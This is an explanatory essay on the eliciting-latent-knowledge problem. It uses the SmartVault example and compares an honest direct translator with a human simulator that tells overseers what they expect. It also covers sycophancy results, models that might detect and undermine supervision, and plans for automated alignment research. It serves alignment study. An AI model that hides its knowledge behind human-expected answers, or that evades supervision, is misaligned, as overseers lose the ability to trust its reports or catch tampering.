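# Detecting AI reporters that simulate human beliefs when the model knows little more than its overseers

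## Two reporters that agree on every question people can label

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of extracting from a trained AI model, in terms people understand, what it has learned about the world, including facts that people cannot observe for themselves. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to keep powerful AI systems under human control, set out the problem in a December 2021 report, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). The people who train a model to answer questions also grade its answers, so training may produce either a model that gives the true answer or one that gives the answer the graders would have reached on their own. These two models behave identically wherever the graders are right. In its announcement of the work, *ARC's first technical report*, ARC described the core of the problem as learning how to map between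 an AI's model of the world and a human's.

### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues explain the problem with an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which guards a diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera, but the vault's many actuators combine in ways too complicated for a person to operate, so an AI system runs them. The core of that system is a predictor, a model that takes in the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that will follow. The owner cannot understand most action sequences but can judge from the predicted footage whether the outcome looks good. Another model learns to predict these judgments, and a search procedure picks the actions whose predicted footage scores best.

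That search does not distinguish a plan that stops the thief from one that lets the thief leave with the diamond while the camera still shows a diamond. Extra cameras make the second kind of plan harder to find, but a capable enough system may find one that works against all of them. To correctly predict footage of a diamond after a successful robbery, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its computation, since otherwise it would predict an empty pedestal. In this sense, the predictor "knows" about the tampering. Christiano and colleagues do not formally define knowledge, but their informal criteria include whether some feature of the model's computation robustly tracks the fact in question, and whether the model predicts better because of that feature.

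If people could ask the predictor whether the footage shows what is really in the room, they could reject every plan for which the answer is no, without understanding how the tampering works. The reporter, a second output attached to the predictor, uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

To train a reporter, people need questions whose answers they already know. The obvious strategy is to let a weak AI operate the vault, so that anyone who examines the footage and the actions can tell everything that happened. Any tampering it attempts will be clumsy enough for people to notice. People label these easy cases, and gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters step by step to reduce its error, fits the reporter to the labels. The hope is that a reporter that answers the easy questions correctly will also do so where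 nobody can label, because the predictor has already inferred what happened and the reporter only needs to translate it.

### Two ways to answer

Christiano and colleagues describe both the predictor and the people as reasoning with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables linked by probabilities, so that observing some of them allows inferences about the rest. The predictor's net might have one variable for every point in space, recording what occupies it. A person's net might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the vault" and "in the robber's pack". They acknowledge that real models will be messier. But they want a training method that works however the predictor reasons, so they reject a method if they find one plausible case where it fails.

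One possible reporter, the direct translator, computes the person's variables from the predictor's. It goes through the points in space, finds the diamond and returns the matching human description. Another, the human simulator, takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor, runs roughly the inference a person would run on them and returns what that person would have concluded. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a shorter statement of the same problem, describes it as a reporter that "correctly translates the observations" and then does its inference in the human's net. The argument doesn't assume that a human simulator wants to deceive anyone, though the name may suggest it.

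Suppose a robber will steal the diamond unless the vault stops him. The chosen action sequence repeatedly reads one location in the computer's memory. The predictor has learned that this corrupts neighbouring locations and is the first step towards corrupting the camera feed. The overseers, who label and check the reporter's answers with whatever tools they have, can see the repeated reads but don't think they matter. The predicted footage shows the diamond on its pedestal. When asked whether the diamond is still there, the direct translator checks the predictor's variables for the room and answers no. The human simulator runs the footage and action log through a model of human reasoning, which finds nothing wrong, and answers yes.

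The two answers can also differ by degree. Christiano and colleagues give probabilities for a version of this case in which people start out pessimistic about the vault. Given the memory reads, the predictor assigns a 49% chance to tampering and the people assign 1%, while both assign a 1% chance to the vault stopping the robber. Either event can produce footage of a safe diamond. On the people's figures, the two explanations are equally likely, so a human simulator given such footage answers that the chance the diamond is really there is about 50%. On the predictor's figures, tampering is 49 times as likely as the vault working, so the direct translator answers about 2%.

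### Why the training loss does not separate them

Let a reporter's loss be the fraction of training questions on which its answer differs from the label. The labels are human judgments, so an ideal human simulator matches every one and has a loss of 0. *ELK Proposal*, a later attempt at a solution, describes the simulator as one that "exactly reproduces the labeling process". The direct translator matches the label whenever the predictor's belief agrees with the overseers' judgment. If the training set contains only questions on which the predictor and the overseers are both right, the translator's loss is also 0, and adding more questions of this kind does not separate the two reporters.

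When two reporters fit the data equally well, which one training produces depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a training procedure to arrive at some functions rather than others. Gradient descent might favour the direct translator, perhaps because looking up an answer is simpler than simulating a person. Christiano and colleagues do not think anyone can rely on this, because the translation becomes more complicated as the predictor's model of the world grows, while the complexity of human reasoning stays the same.

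Now let k of the n labels be wrong on questions where the predictor is right. The human simulator reproduces each mistake, so its loss stays at 0, while the direct translator gives the true answers and its loss rises to k/n. Training now favors the human simulator. This happens only if the mistakes are systematic, such as a misjudgment people make whenever a certain kind of scene comes up, because a network can learn that pattern. A slip of the finger that nothing in the footage could predict raises both reporters' losses equally.

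Accurate labels do not quite guarantee that the two reporters score equally either. If the overseers are right and the predictor is wrong, the direct translator repeats the predictor's mistake and is penalized, while the simulator again matches the label. Christiano and colleagues run into this problem in a variant of the training scheme where a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the other people watching, and then labels the result from inside knowledge. Such an operator may occasionally think of a trick that fools the AI as well.

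A small experiment shows how a flawed training signal can reward honest and compliant answers equally. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct. The model earned 1 point for correctly rejecting a wrong sum and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for wrongly endorsing one. If the reward for wrong endorsements was spread evenly over that range, endorsing everything would earn as many points on average as judging honestly. Ordinary training on this reward barely changed the false-positive rate, which was 47.4% before training and 47.9% after. The rate fell to 21.6% when each training prompt also described how suggestible the evaluator was and the final test described a strict one, although three of the nine training runs showed no such gain. Because the task is tiny and the model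 was sycophantic from the outset, the result illustrates the tie but is little evidence of how often it occurs. Harris and colleagues draw the same distinction between errors that a model may smooth over and systematic errors that it has an incentive to fit.

Researchers differ on how much label errors matter. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, treated them as the central obstacle, arguing that the best predictor of a set of human labels will always be one that models the human who produced them. Christiano and colleagues discuss label errors in an appendix, because training could arrive at the human simulator even with perfect labels, and because a method that did favour the direct translator on perfect labels would tolerate a few bad ones. They note that if a reporter needs only 10,000 examples, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 is tolerable, whereas getting a billion labels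 without a mistake would require a rate near one in a billion.

The appendix also proposes ways to stay within that margin. Trainers could penalise only answers that people confidently judge to be worse than some alternative. An AI critic could point out how a judgment might be mistaken, so that people withhold a label when in doubt, though the appendix concedes that a sufficiently sophisticated AI might talk a person into doubting anything. Researchers could look for methods that learn from fewer examples, provided these do not favour the simulator. They could also trace the handful of labels that pull a reporter towards simulation and re-examine them. All of this seems worth doing, but even if it worked, it would only restore the tie between the two reporters and would not give the translator an advantage.

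### Four kinds of question

The table sorts questions by who is right about them and shows where the two reporters give different answers. Here we assume that the translator always reports the predictor's belief accurately and that the simulator always predicts correctly what the overseers would conclude.

| Who is right | Direct translator | Human simulator | Do the answers differ? | Whom does the overseers' label favour? |
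|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Right | Right | No | Neither |
| Only the predictor | Right | Wrong or unsure | Yes | Human simulator |
| Only the overseers | Wrong or unsure | Right | Yes | Human simulator |
| Neither | Wrong | Wrong | Only if the errors differ | Human simulator, if the errors differ |

The knowledge gap consists of the questions on which the predictor is right and the overseers, judging as they normally do, are wrong or do not know. A divergent case is any question on which the two reporters give different answers. Divergent cases also include questions that only the overseers get right, and sometimes questions that everyone gets wrong. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are the same, so the last row contains no divergent cases for such questions. The number of questions in each row depends on the model and its overseers, and has to be determined empirically.

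The direct translator is wrong in two of the four rows but honest in all of them. A statement is honest if it matches what the speaker believes, whether or not it is true. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measured honesty by comparing what language models stated under pressure to lie with what they answered when asked neutrally, and accuracy by comparing the neutral answers with the truth. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). According to *Truthful AI* (2021), an AI system could systematically state falsehoods and still be honest. A direct translator attached to a badly mistaken predictor would be such a system.

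However, Ren and colleagues' test would not expose a human simulator. They define a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nobody is pressing it to lie. A human simulator could give the same human-sounding answer with and without pressure, and so pass as honest even when the predictor's computation supported the opposite answer. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges that honesty has no operational definition when researchers have no insight into what a model assesses to be true.

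### Which questions count

The ARC problem covers only questions with unambiguous answers about concrete facts, a restriction that Christiano and colleagues call narrow elicitation. A wrong answer counts as a failure only if the model understands the question, the answer is plainly false, and the model knows it is false. Swapping the diamond for a fake and running off with the original is clearly robbery, but replacing its carbon atoms one at a time over many years is a borderline case, which they set aside. They also don't require a good answer to a question built on a confused idea, such as whether miasma caused an outbreak of flu. But if a bioterrorist poisoned the guests at a party, an answer that blamed miasma would be wrong even by the standards of people who believe in miasma.

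The restriction excludes questions of value and questions that people lack the concepts to ask. Christiano and colleagues think the remaining questions may be enough for safety, since whether people are alive and well, or whether a camera shows what is in front of it, should seldom be borderline while things are going well. The restriction also means that any question on which the two reporters disagree has a right answer, which someone with enough time and better instruments might be able to find.

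The vault is frightening because its AI can exploit facts about memory chips that its owner has never heard of, so the most important questions fall in the table's second row. The question here is what changes when a model knows little more than its overseers, so that few questions fall in that row.

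## The case for relying on a small gap

If a model knows little more than its overseers, an honest reporter and a human simulator should give different answers to only a few questions, and the overseers may be able to investigate those. On this view, a human simulator matters much less in a model at roughly human level than in one far beyond it. No published text appears to state the full argument. The version below is a reconstruction from claims that several researchers made, mostly in defence of larger plans, and none of them should be assumed to endorse all of it.

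1. The model knows little that its overseers do not.
2. The direct translator and the human simulator therefore seldom disagree.
3. Where they do disagree, the knowledge that the overseers lack is within human reach, so a check (more time, better tools, an experiment or a proof) can settle the case.
4. A human simulator will therefore either be found or do little harm.
5. Models at this level are useful enough to help solve the problem for stronger ones.

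Step 4 is the conclusion about safety. Step 5 explains why anyone would want safety that may last only while models stay near human level.

### Two kinds of optimism

Christiano and colleagues describe a similar view, though they do not hold it. In their view, people who expect AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what their makers intend) to work out in practice seem to rely on one of two hopes. Some hope that eliciting a model's knowledge will be easy at any level of capability. Training on easy questions might be enough, or another method might work, such as interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings. Others accept that the problem will become real for superintelligent systems, but hope that until then people will train only weaker systems, on tasks that break down into pieces a person can understand. Those systems would then help to reach a more stable position, perhaps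 by solving alignment themselves.

The small-gap argument is a variant of the hope about weaker systems, but it is bolder because, in its plainest form, it assumes that the gap is small to begin with. The hope that Christiano and colleagues describe depends on techniques that shrink the gap by improving the overseers' judgment. These include debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge, and recursive reward modeling, in which AI assistants help people evaluate the work of other AI systems. A defender of the small-gap argument would benefit from adopting these techniques too.

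Christiano and colleagues had met nobody willing to leave the problem unsolved if it turned out to be real. In their example, AI systems are building a factory in Tanzania, and people understand so little that they cannot tell whether it will make nanodrones designed to kill everyone. The disagreement is about whether people must solve the problem before AI systems can help with it.

### How little the model must know

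Collin Burns, who works on reading a model's beliefs from its internal activity, gave a simple version of the first premise in December 2022. He wrote that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was at most at human level, so human feedback was "more or less sufficient" to align it. He was contrasting it with much stronger future models, for which he expected human feedback to fail. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic similarly judged that people could still understand what the models of late 2025 were doing by reviewing it directly. Some records of a model's work had grown so long that reviewers wanted another model's help to read them, but he attributed this to the amount of work rather than its difficulty.

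"Human level" is a loose description of such systems. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at the AI company OpenAI, discussed this in the podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023). Language models at the time were far better than people at translation and recalling facts, but worse at arithmetic. Filan pointed out that hardly anyone could know as many facts as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model that year. So if the first premise is about any single overseer's memory, it was already false in 2023.

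This did not much trouble Leike, who thought a large store of facts was not particularly frightening. He worried more about whether a model could tell coherent lies, copy itself out of the company's computers or persuade an engineer to copy it out. That answer may be adequate for the risk of a takeover, but it doesn't help with a reporter that gives wrong answers without any plan.

A better defence is to count what the overseers know as a group, including what they can find with reference works and search tools. Users could have looked up many of the facts that GPT-4 could recall and they could not in a few minutes. However, if the overseers would not ordinarily look them up, these facts still belong to the knowledge gap, and the defence then depends on how much effort checking takes.

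### From a small gap to rare disagreement

The second premise looks like a restatement of the first, but it needs an extra assumption. Let g be the knowledge gap as a share of all questions, h the share that only the overseers get right, and e the share on which both are wrong in different ways. If each reporter works exactly as described, the two disagree on a share

d = g + h + e

of all questions. A small gap keeps g small and says nothing about h. Suppose the predictor and the overseers each answer 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and never miss the same one. The knowledge gap is then 10%, but the reporters disagree on 20% of the questions. Disagreement is rare only if the predictor also gets right nearly everything that the overseers do.

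This matters less for safety because the human simulator gives the better answer on questions that only the overseers get right. The dangerous disagreements are therefore mostly those inside the knowledge gap. The defender needs to claim only that the human simulator is seldom wrong where the predictor is right, rather than that the reporters seldom disagree.

### Knowledge within human reach

The third premise draws on the common observation that recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one. Leike (2022), in *Alignment MVP*, applied this to alignment research and said he found it much easier to tell whether an idea was promising than to come up with a promising one. *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* relies on the same asymmetry. Its approach does not require people to start with accurate beliefs, as long as they can recognise good work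 by the AI.

An example from Christiano and colleagues shows how an observer can miss something they are capable of finding and understanding. Suppose the SmartVault's camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could think of. A human operator who wants to fool an observer thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and bases a plan on number 9. The observer watches the footage, thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone has exploited them, and wrongly concludes that the camera is working. The observer would understand the trick at once if the operator explained it, and a check of all hundred vulnerabilities would also find it.

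Now suppose that the vault's AI corrupts the camera's memory by exploiting a fact about transistors that nobody has discovered. Going through the list would no longer help, and an explanation would have to begin with new physics. The third premise is, in effect, that nearly all of a human-level model's advantages are like vulnerability number 9.

Even then, somebody has to do the checking. Leike told Filan that if AI systems did as much research as millions of people, nobody could look at all of it in detail, and reviewers would miss important bugs. This could happen even if each piece were entirely comprehensible. The premise therefore has to cover the effort that checks take as well as their reliability, because a large amount of easy work can overwhelm overseers who would have caught any single mistake.

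In replies to critics of his 2022 post, Leike separated a strong claim, that people would accept no bad alignment proposals, from a weaker one, that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at generating them. He considered the strong claim unlikely and did not rely on it, though he thought that if it held, human feedback alone should in principle be enough for his purposes. The small-gap argument needs a claim between these two, that its checks catch the most important errors even if they miss others.

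### Found, or nearly harmless

Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, comes closest to drawing the conclusion in step 4. In *Success without dignity* (2023), he sketched how the world might avoid an AI takeover without much improvement in safety research. A model that has learned human concepts from text could learn either to do what its supervisor hopes or to fool the supervisor. Karnofsky thought that fooling the supervisor might be too hard under even a basic audit, "especially for merely human-level-ish AI", and that training might therefore select against it. He also imagined AI watchdogs trained to argue that other systems were dangerous, with people examining a random sample of those arguments in depth. He offered all this as a possibility, and also found it plausible that alignment at this level would be "fiendishly hard".

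The reasoning only partly applies to human simulators. A model that sets out to fool people has to plan the deception and keep it consistent, and a weak model may fail at both. A human simulator only has to predict what people would conclude, which is a natural skill for a system trained on human writing. If audits work against it, they work by correcting labels. When an audit overturns the overseers' first judgment, a reporter that simulates first judgments gets that question wrong, while a direct translator with a well-informed predictor gets it right.

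Christiano and colleagues argue that translation gets harder as the predictor's model of the world grows. If so, translating may be easier than simulating a human while that model is still simple, and training might then favour translation. This is another reason to expect fewer human simulators near human level. But a small knowledge gap does not guarantee a simple predictor, because a model could represent the world in a complicated and unfamiliar way and still know no more than its overseers.

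### Using human-level models to align stronger ones

The fifth premise has the clearest history. Leike's 2022 post proposed a "minimal viable product" for alignment, borrowing software companies' term for the simplest useful version of a product. Here the product was an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems. It would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, since machines can work faster and try many things in parallel. Leike asked what the best of 100 or 1,000,000 alignment ideas from a future language model would look like.

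Leike argued that such a system needs only limited alignment. It could do its research without acting in the physical world or using the open internet, and it would not have to tell people everything it knew about a topic, as long as it sometimes told them something helpful. This is the most direct support for the idea that an imperfect reporter might do little harm, but Leike was writing about models that leave things out, and a human simulator also makes false claims.

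His remark about the best of a million ideas raises a problem for the small-gap argument. Somebody has to pick the best idea, and if people pick the one that looks best to them, they are running the same kind of search as the SmartVault. A larger pool contains more good ideas, but also more ideas whose flaws the reviewers miss.

OpenAI turned the idea into a programme in July 2023, when *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist. The team would have 20% of the computing power the company had secured to date, and it aimed to solve superintelligence alignment within four years. Its first goal was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then run it on vast amounts of computing power. To align this researcher, the team planned to develop a training method for tasks that people find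 difficult to evaluate, and to search the resulting model for problematic behaviour and internals. It would test the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models and confirming that it could detect the worst kinds of misalignment.

Leike told Filan that he expected the first automated researcher to work out how to align the next version of itself, which would do the same for its successor, rather than start on superintelligence. People would hand over research in small, self-contained tasks, and he thought the system would have to take on 99% or 99.9% of them before it multiplied research output many times over. He was also willing to give up some capability for a more trustworthy system, since a researcher that OpenAI used internally would not have to compete in the market.

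Neither document relies on the gap staying small. OpenAI said that people would not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves, and planned to study how models generalize from tasks people can supervise to tasks they cannot. OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) studied this by training stronger models on labels from weaker ones, and described the set-up as a general way to study problems like ELK experimentally.

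OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike had both left the company. The team was less than a year old, and its deadline was mid-2027. The idea of automating alignment research has outlasted the team. In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith borrowed Leike's term for systems that do alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. He thought there was "a real shot" at automating the research safely, though he also found failure plausible. Hubinger calls it a very good plan to get as far as possible with easier problems and then use the best available model to work on the hard ones.

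### Two conclusions that need different premises

Step 4 claims both that the overseers would detect a human simulator and that an undetected one would do little harm. These claims depend on different things, and a fact that supports one can undermine the other, though the two are easy to confuse.

The overseers can detect a human simulator from its answers only if some of those answers differ from a direct translator's, so detection is harder when the two rarely disagree. If they differ on 1 question in 1,000, then 100 randomly chosen checks have only about a 10% chance of including such a question. The overseers can improve those odds if they know which questions are likely to separate the two reporters, but a human simulator's mistakes go unnoticed on questions that seem unremarkable to the overseers.

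Overseers who find a wrong answer also have to show that the predictor knew the right one, because a direct translator repeats the predictor's mistakes. In the SmartVault, a correct forecast of faked footage is some evidence that the predictor knew. For many other questions, a check can establish the truth without showing what the predictor believed.

The claim about harm does not depend on anyone checking the reporter's answers. A human simulator tells the overseers what they would have concluded anyway, so if their own judgment was good enough to act on, its answers should be too. The expected harm from its mistakes inside the knowledge gap is roughly g × c per question, where c is the average harm from a wrong answer there. A small g keeps this low unless c is large. In the SmartVault, a single wrong answer can lead to the loss of the diamond, and the search for plans that look good will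 tend to find the cases where the owner's judgment fails. The overseers might also trust the reporter more than they trust themselves, and take risks they would otherwise avoid.

The hundred vulnerabilities show how much the two claims can differ. A careful-human simulator would predict what the overseers would conclude after a thorough check, not what they think at first. It would consider every vulnerability on the list and report the trick with number 9. Christiano and colleagues describe a similar reporter that makes the best inference it can with human concepts, and point out that it would miss a human operator's tampering only where the predictor also missed it. In those cases, the direct translator would also be wrong. No test of this kind could expose such a reporter, and it would do no more harm than an honest one as long as all the tampering is of a kind people can understand.

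| Assumption | Does detection depend on it? | Does low harm depend on it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model knows little that its overseers do not | Only so far as it keeps the missing knowledge checkable | Yes |
| The two reporters seldom disagree | No, rare disagreement makes detection harder | Only for disagreements where the human simulator is wrong |
| A check can settle disagreements | Yes, and the checks must land on divergent cases | No, unless overseers count on checks to stop costly errors |
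| Overseers can tell what the predictor knew | Yes | No |
| Wrong answers are not concentrated where the stakes are high | No | Yes |
| Models at this level can help align stronger ones | No | No, but it gives a reason to accept the remaining risk |

A defender can try to combine the two claims by arguing that checks will expose a human simulator that is often wrong, while one that is seldom wrong will do little damage. This is probably the best form of the argument, but it doesn't cover errors that are too rare to turn up in a sample of checks and serious enough that even one matters.

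### Where critics part from the argument

Critics object at different points, and some of them accept a good deal of the argument.

- Some doubt that the gap will stay small for long enough. Christiano and colleagues fear that a method which works at human level may fail soon afterwards, before anyone has had time to develop another. Karnofsky accepts that there might be only months between roughly human-level AI and far more capable systems, but thinks that human-level systems could get a lot of work done in that time.
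- Others doubt that people can recognise good alignment research. Critics of Leike's post argued that, of all the proposals that would convince a reviewer, only a small fraction would be sound. The same reasoning would count against proposals that people write, so it can't settle the matter alone, but it does show that a convincing proposal needs some other reason for trust.
- OpenAI's announcement acknowledged in a footnote that other assumptions might fail too, including that models cannot detect and undermine supervision during training. A model that could tell when people were checking might pass every check without knowing more than they do about anything else.
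- Hubinger accepts that people could still review the models of late 2025, but denies that success with those models says much about cases that nobody can verify. He adds that aligning an automated researcher may itself require solving some of the hard problems it was supposed to solve.
- *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* raises the possibility that AI research assistants will advance AI capabilities into dangerous territory before they finish the work on alignment. It also cites a point from Nate Soares, a critic of optimistic alignment plans, that some necessary parts of alignment research may be very hard to speed up in calendar time. Leike had conceded part of this in 2022, since most empirical alignment research resembles ordinary machine-learning research, and a system that can do one may already be automating the other.

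## The case that a small gap proves too little

ARC's researchers could accept everything the small-gap argument claims about today's models and still refuse to rely on it. Christiano and colleagues say the failures they study may arise only in very capable AI, and may never arise. They fear that a method that works at human level may fail soon after models pass that level, so they want one that works however capable the model becomes. Success at a small knowledge gap is weak evidence that a method will keep working as the gap grows.

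### Failure with little warning

Christiano and colleagues argue that any method that depends on AI systems being unable to outsmart people could fail very quickly once the systems become superhuman "in key domains". Researchers may find such failures hard to study in advance because the available models are too weak to show them. By the time the experiments become straightforward, there may be little time left to act on the results. Rapid progress in AI would make these problems worse.

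A human simulator would give overseers especially little warning that a predictor was gradually learning facts they lack. As the predictor learned more, a direct translator's answers would begin to differ from what the overseers expect, and they may notice and ask why. A human simulator's answers would keep matching their expectations as closely as before. Judging the two reporters by agreement with the overseers would therefore make the honest one appear to get worse while the simulator appeared unchanged.

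The messiness of real networks might delay the failure. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with made-up figures. A method that works on a single tidy Bayes net of up to a billion parameters might work on a real network of up to a trillion, because most of the real network's parameters would not belong to any one such model. But the method would still fail above some size, and nobody would know that size beforehand.

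A defender of the small-gap argument can accept all this and reply that a method may be useful on the present model even if it fails on a later one, provided that people stop relying on it in time. To know when to stop, they would have to compare the model's knowledge with their own in each domain, since a model that is ordinary at most tasks may be far ahead of people in a single field. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend on measuring the gap, which agreement between the reporter and its overseers does not do.

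### The builder and the breaker

Christiano and colleagues look for a lasting method by playing a game on paper between a builder, who proposes training methods, and a breaker, who tries to defeat them. Each round has four steps.

1. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter.
2. The breaker describes a possible world in which the method might fail, including how the predictor works inside and how people answer questions.
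3. The builder describes the honest reporter that training ought to produce in that world.
4. The breaker describes a dishonest reporter that training might produce instead.

The builder may then argue that the breaker's story is inconsistent, or that training would produce the honest reporter after all. If the builder is right, the breaker has to find another story; otherwise, the builder has to find another method. The game ends with a method nobody can break on paper, or a story that defeats every method anyone can think of.

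This is worst-case analysis, since one plausible failure is enough to reject a method. The breaker may use stories that seem unlikely, as long as they are plausible. This approach lets researchers test many ideas on paper in the time it would take to implement one. Christiano and colleagues do not claim that aligning powerful AI requires working this way, and Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

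One objection is that a counterexample shows only that a dishonest reporter is possible, while someone deciding whether to use a particular human-level model needs to know how likely one is. This seems right, and ARC's own practical advice is less strict than its research method. If Christiano and colleagues were given a powerful AI with little time to prepare, they would train many reporters on different data and with different penalties, and treat an action as suspect if any of them reported tampering. They would also use AI assistance to improve human judgment as far as possible and add deliberately tricky cases. They thought this might have a good chance of catching many bad reporters, but expected it almost certainly to fail for large enough models that do their own learning or optimisation while they run.

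So the two sides disagree less about what to do with a human-level model than about what its success would show. The defender still has to base a probability on something, and a failure to find human simulators is evidence only if the search could have found them, which is the subject of the next round of the game.

### Labels from someone who knows the trick

The two reporters answer easy questions the same way, so the builder looks for cases that would fool an observer but where somebody still knows the truth. To create such cases, a trusted operator tries to fool the people watching and then labels the result.

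Planning a trick is easier than detecting one. The operator needs only one idea that works, while an equally clever observer has to guess which of the camera's hundred vulnerabilities she exploited, and may check the wrong ones. The imbalance can be far greater. If the operator encrypts a text, an equally knowledgeable observer might need an exponentially long time to work out what it said.

A reporter that copies the observers' conclusions gets these cases wrong. The direct translator gets them right whenever the predictor has modelled the trick correctly, so training now favours the direct translator. An operator's label serves the same purpose as a check in the small-gap argument but takes less work, because the operator already knows what she did.

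The breaker replies that the operator is human too, so the observers could follow her plan if she explained it. A reporter could therefore match her labels without using the predictor's beliefs about the room. Such a reporter is the careful-human simulator, which makes the best inference it can with human concepts instead of copying an observer's hurried reasoning.

A reporter that searches human ideas could not uncover every trick, since the encrypted text would defeat it too. But it only has to do as well as the predictor. To predict that the footage will look normal after the operator hacks the camera, the predictor must have identified the vulnerability she used. If the reporter searches equally well, it will identify the vulnerability too. Where the predictor missed the trick, the direct translator is also wrong, so there is no training question on which the direct translator does better.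 Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that this step hides some subtleties about computation. Some searches may take more computation than reading the answer from the predictor, which has already done the work, but they had found no training set that guaranteed this.

The table compares the careful-human simulator with the other reporters, assuming that the predictor understands the tampering in every row.

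| Kind of tampering | Simulator of first judgments | Careful-human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious from the footage or actions | Reports it | Reports it | Reports it |
| Hidden, but a person could think of it | Misses it | Reports it | Reports it |
| Relies on facts that no person knows | Misses it | Misses it | Reports it |

The transistor attack on the camera's memory belongs in the last row. A reporter trained to predict the operator's answers would have to imagine a person carrying out that sequence of actions. Such a person would most likely have hit on it by luck, without knowing what it did, so the reporter would answer that the diamond was safe. Christiano and colleagues concede that luck is not really the best explanation for such an improbable sequence. The best explanation might be that a more intelligent AI has killed the operator and now makes the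 decisions. A reporter that predicted this AI's answers would be no safer.

### What checking leaves behind

Operators and checks can supply labels for the table's first two rows, but not for the third. Suppose the overseers check 10,000 training questions and overturn their first judgment on 100, and the predictor was right about all 10,000. On the corrected labels, a simulator of first judgments has a loss of 1%, while the direct translator and the careful-human simulator both have a loss of 0. If the three reporters were equally likely at the start, the remaining two now each have a probability of one half. Checking another million questions in the same way would not change those probabilities. The checks are useful for removing a simulator of first judgments, but they don't help overseers tell which of the other two they have.

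More thorough checks do not obviously solve this. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a review of 197 proposals entered in a contest in early 2022, discusses training on a series of increasingly careful overseers, H(1) to H(N). Entrants hoped the reporter would extrapolate from the series to the truth. The objection was that it might instead simulate some H(M), an overseer more careful than any in the training data who still misses some kinds of tampering.

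One could tag each answer with the number of the overseer who gave it, so that the reporter must also reproduce the early overseers' errors. A single H(M) would then score badly. But the easiest way to score well at every level may be to model the whole process that produced the labels. Such a reporter might behave badly when asked for the verdict of an overseer far beyond the series, because no real overseer could have produced an answer with that number.

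The small-gap reply is most persuasive here. If the predictor has almost no knowledge beyond human reach, the third row of the table is almost empty, and the overseers would lose little by relying on a careful-human simulator. The table also suggests that the harm from such a simulator is limited by the knowledge gap that remains after a check, which may be much smaller than the gap in first judgments.

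This reply explains why the overseers are safe from harm, but they still don't know which reporter they have. That matters when they use the same recipe on a stronger model. A careful-human simulator would have passed every check on the weaker model, and the overseers might take that record as evidence that their method produces honest reporters. The record would be equally good evidence that the method produces careful-human simulators, which would fail when the stronger model learned something the checks couldn't cover. A small gap is therefore a good reason to use the present reporter, but a much weaker reason to trust one trained the same way on a stronger model.

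### When AI systems do the science

The builder next proposes to empty the third row by teaching people what the predictor knows. Christiano and colleagues use "doing science" for all the ways people improve their picture of the world, from reading books to running experiments. If a model learns faster than people can, AI assistants might speed up science enough for people to keep pace. People could then use their improved understanding to operate the vault, use tricks that nobody could have devised before, and label the results correctly. A reporter limited to the old human concepts would get those cases wrong.

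The assistants could be misaligned, and methods such as debate are meant to prevent that. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these methods succeed and the assistants report their findings honestly. They still see a problem, because the predictor gets its knowledge from gradient descent, while science proceeds by steps that people understand, and nothing guarantees that the two produce the same knowledge for the same amount of computation.

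Their example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A future version that made better predictions might cost much less to train than a model that could explain why a particular protein folds as it does. Biology could conceivably reach a point where the best way to make predictions is to train large networks that people know little about except that they work.

Christiano and colleagues want a competitive solution, one that takes only a little more computation than training the same system with no safeguards. A method that needs far more might work but go unused. With limited computation, assisted science may not uncover everything the predictor knows. Training could then produce a reporter that makes the best possible inferences from everything people have learned. The overseers and their assistants would find no errors in it, but it would miss tampering that relied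 on what they had not yet learned.

The builder can next try imitative generalization, which searches directly for the changes to human beliefs that would most improve people's predictions. This search might find knowledge with as little compute as gradient descent. In the worst case, though, the best-predicting model of the world contains nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber", and a person who adopted it could no longer label the questions that matter. Christiano and colleagues still thought that people might recognise the right correspondence if they examined such a model directly, but they could not describe a method that would work for every model.

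Most of this looks less threatening when the gap is small. The overseers have little science to do to catch up, and they may be willing to do it. They can also check many predictions without an explanation. For example, a laboratory can determine a protein's structure by experiment without knowing why it folds that way. But AlphaFold has a large advantage in one narrow field and no general ability. A model could be at human level overall and still have learned something in that field that would take people years to reconstruct. A small overall gap is therefore reassuring only in domains where overseers are willing to do the work of catching up.

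The Alignment Research Center (ARC) considered its own case unsettled. It used "human simulator" here to mean a reporter that predicts the limit of a process in which AI helps people train further AI, which helps them in turn. Such a reporter might be too slow or too complex for training to find, or it might answer every question correctly. The review called for an argument that one of these is true but identified none.

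### Two theorems about simulating the evaluator

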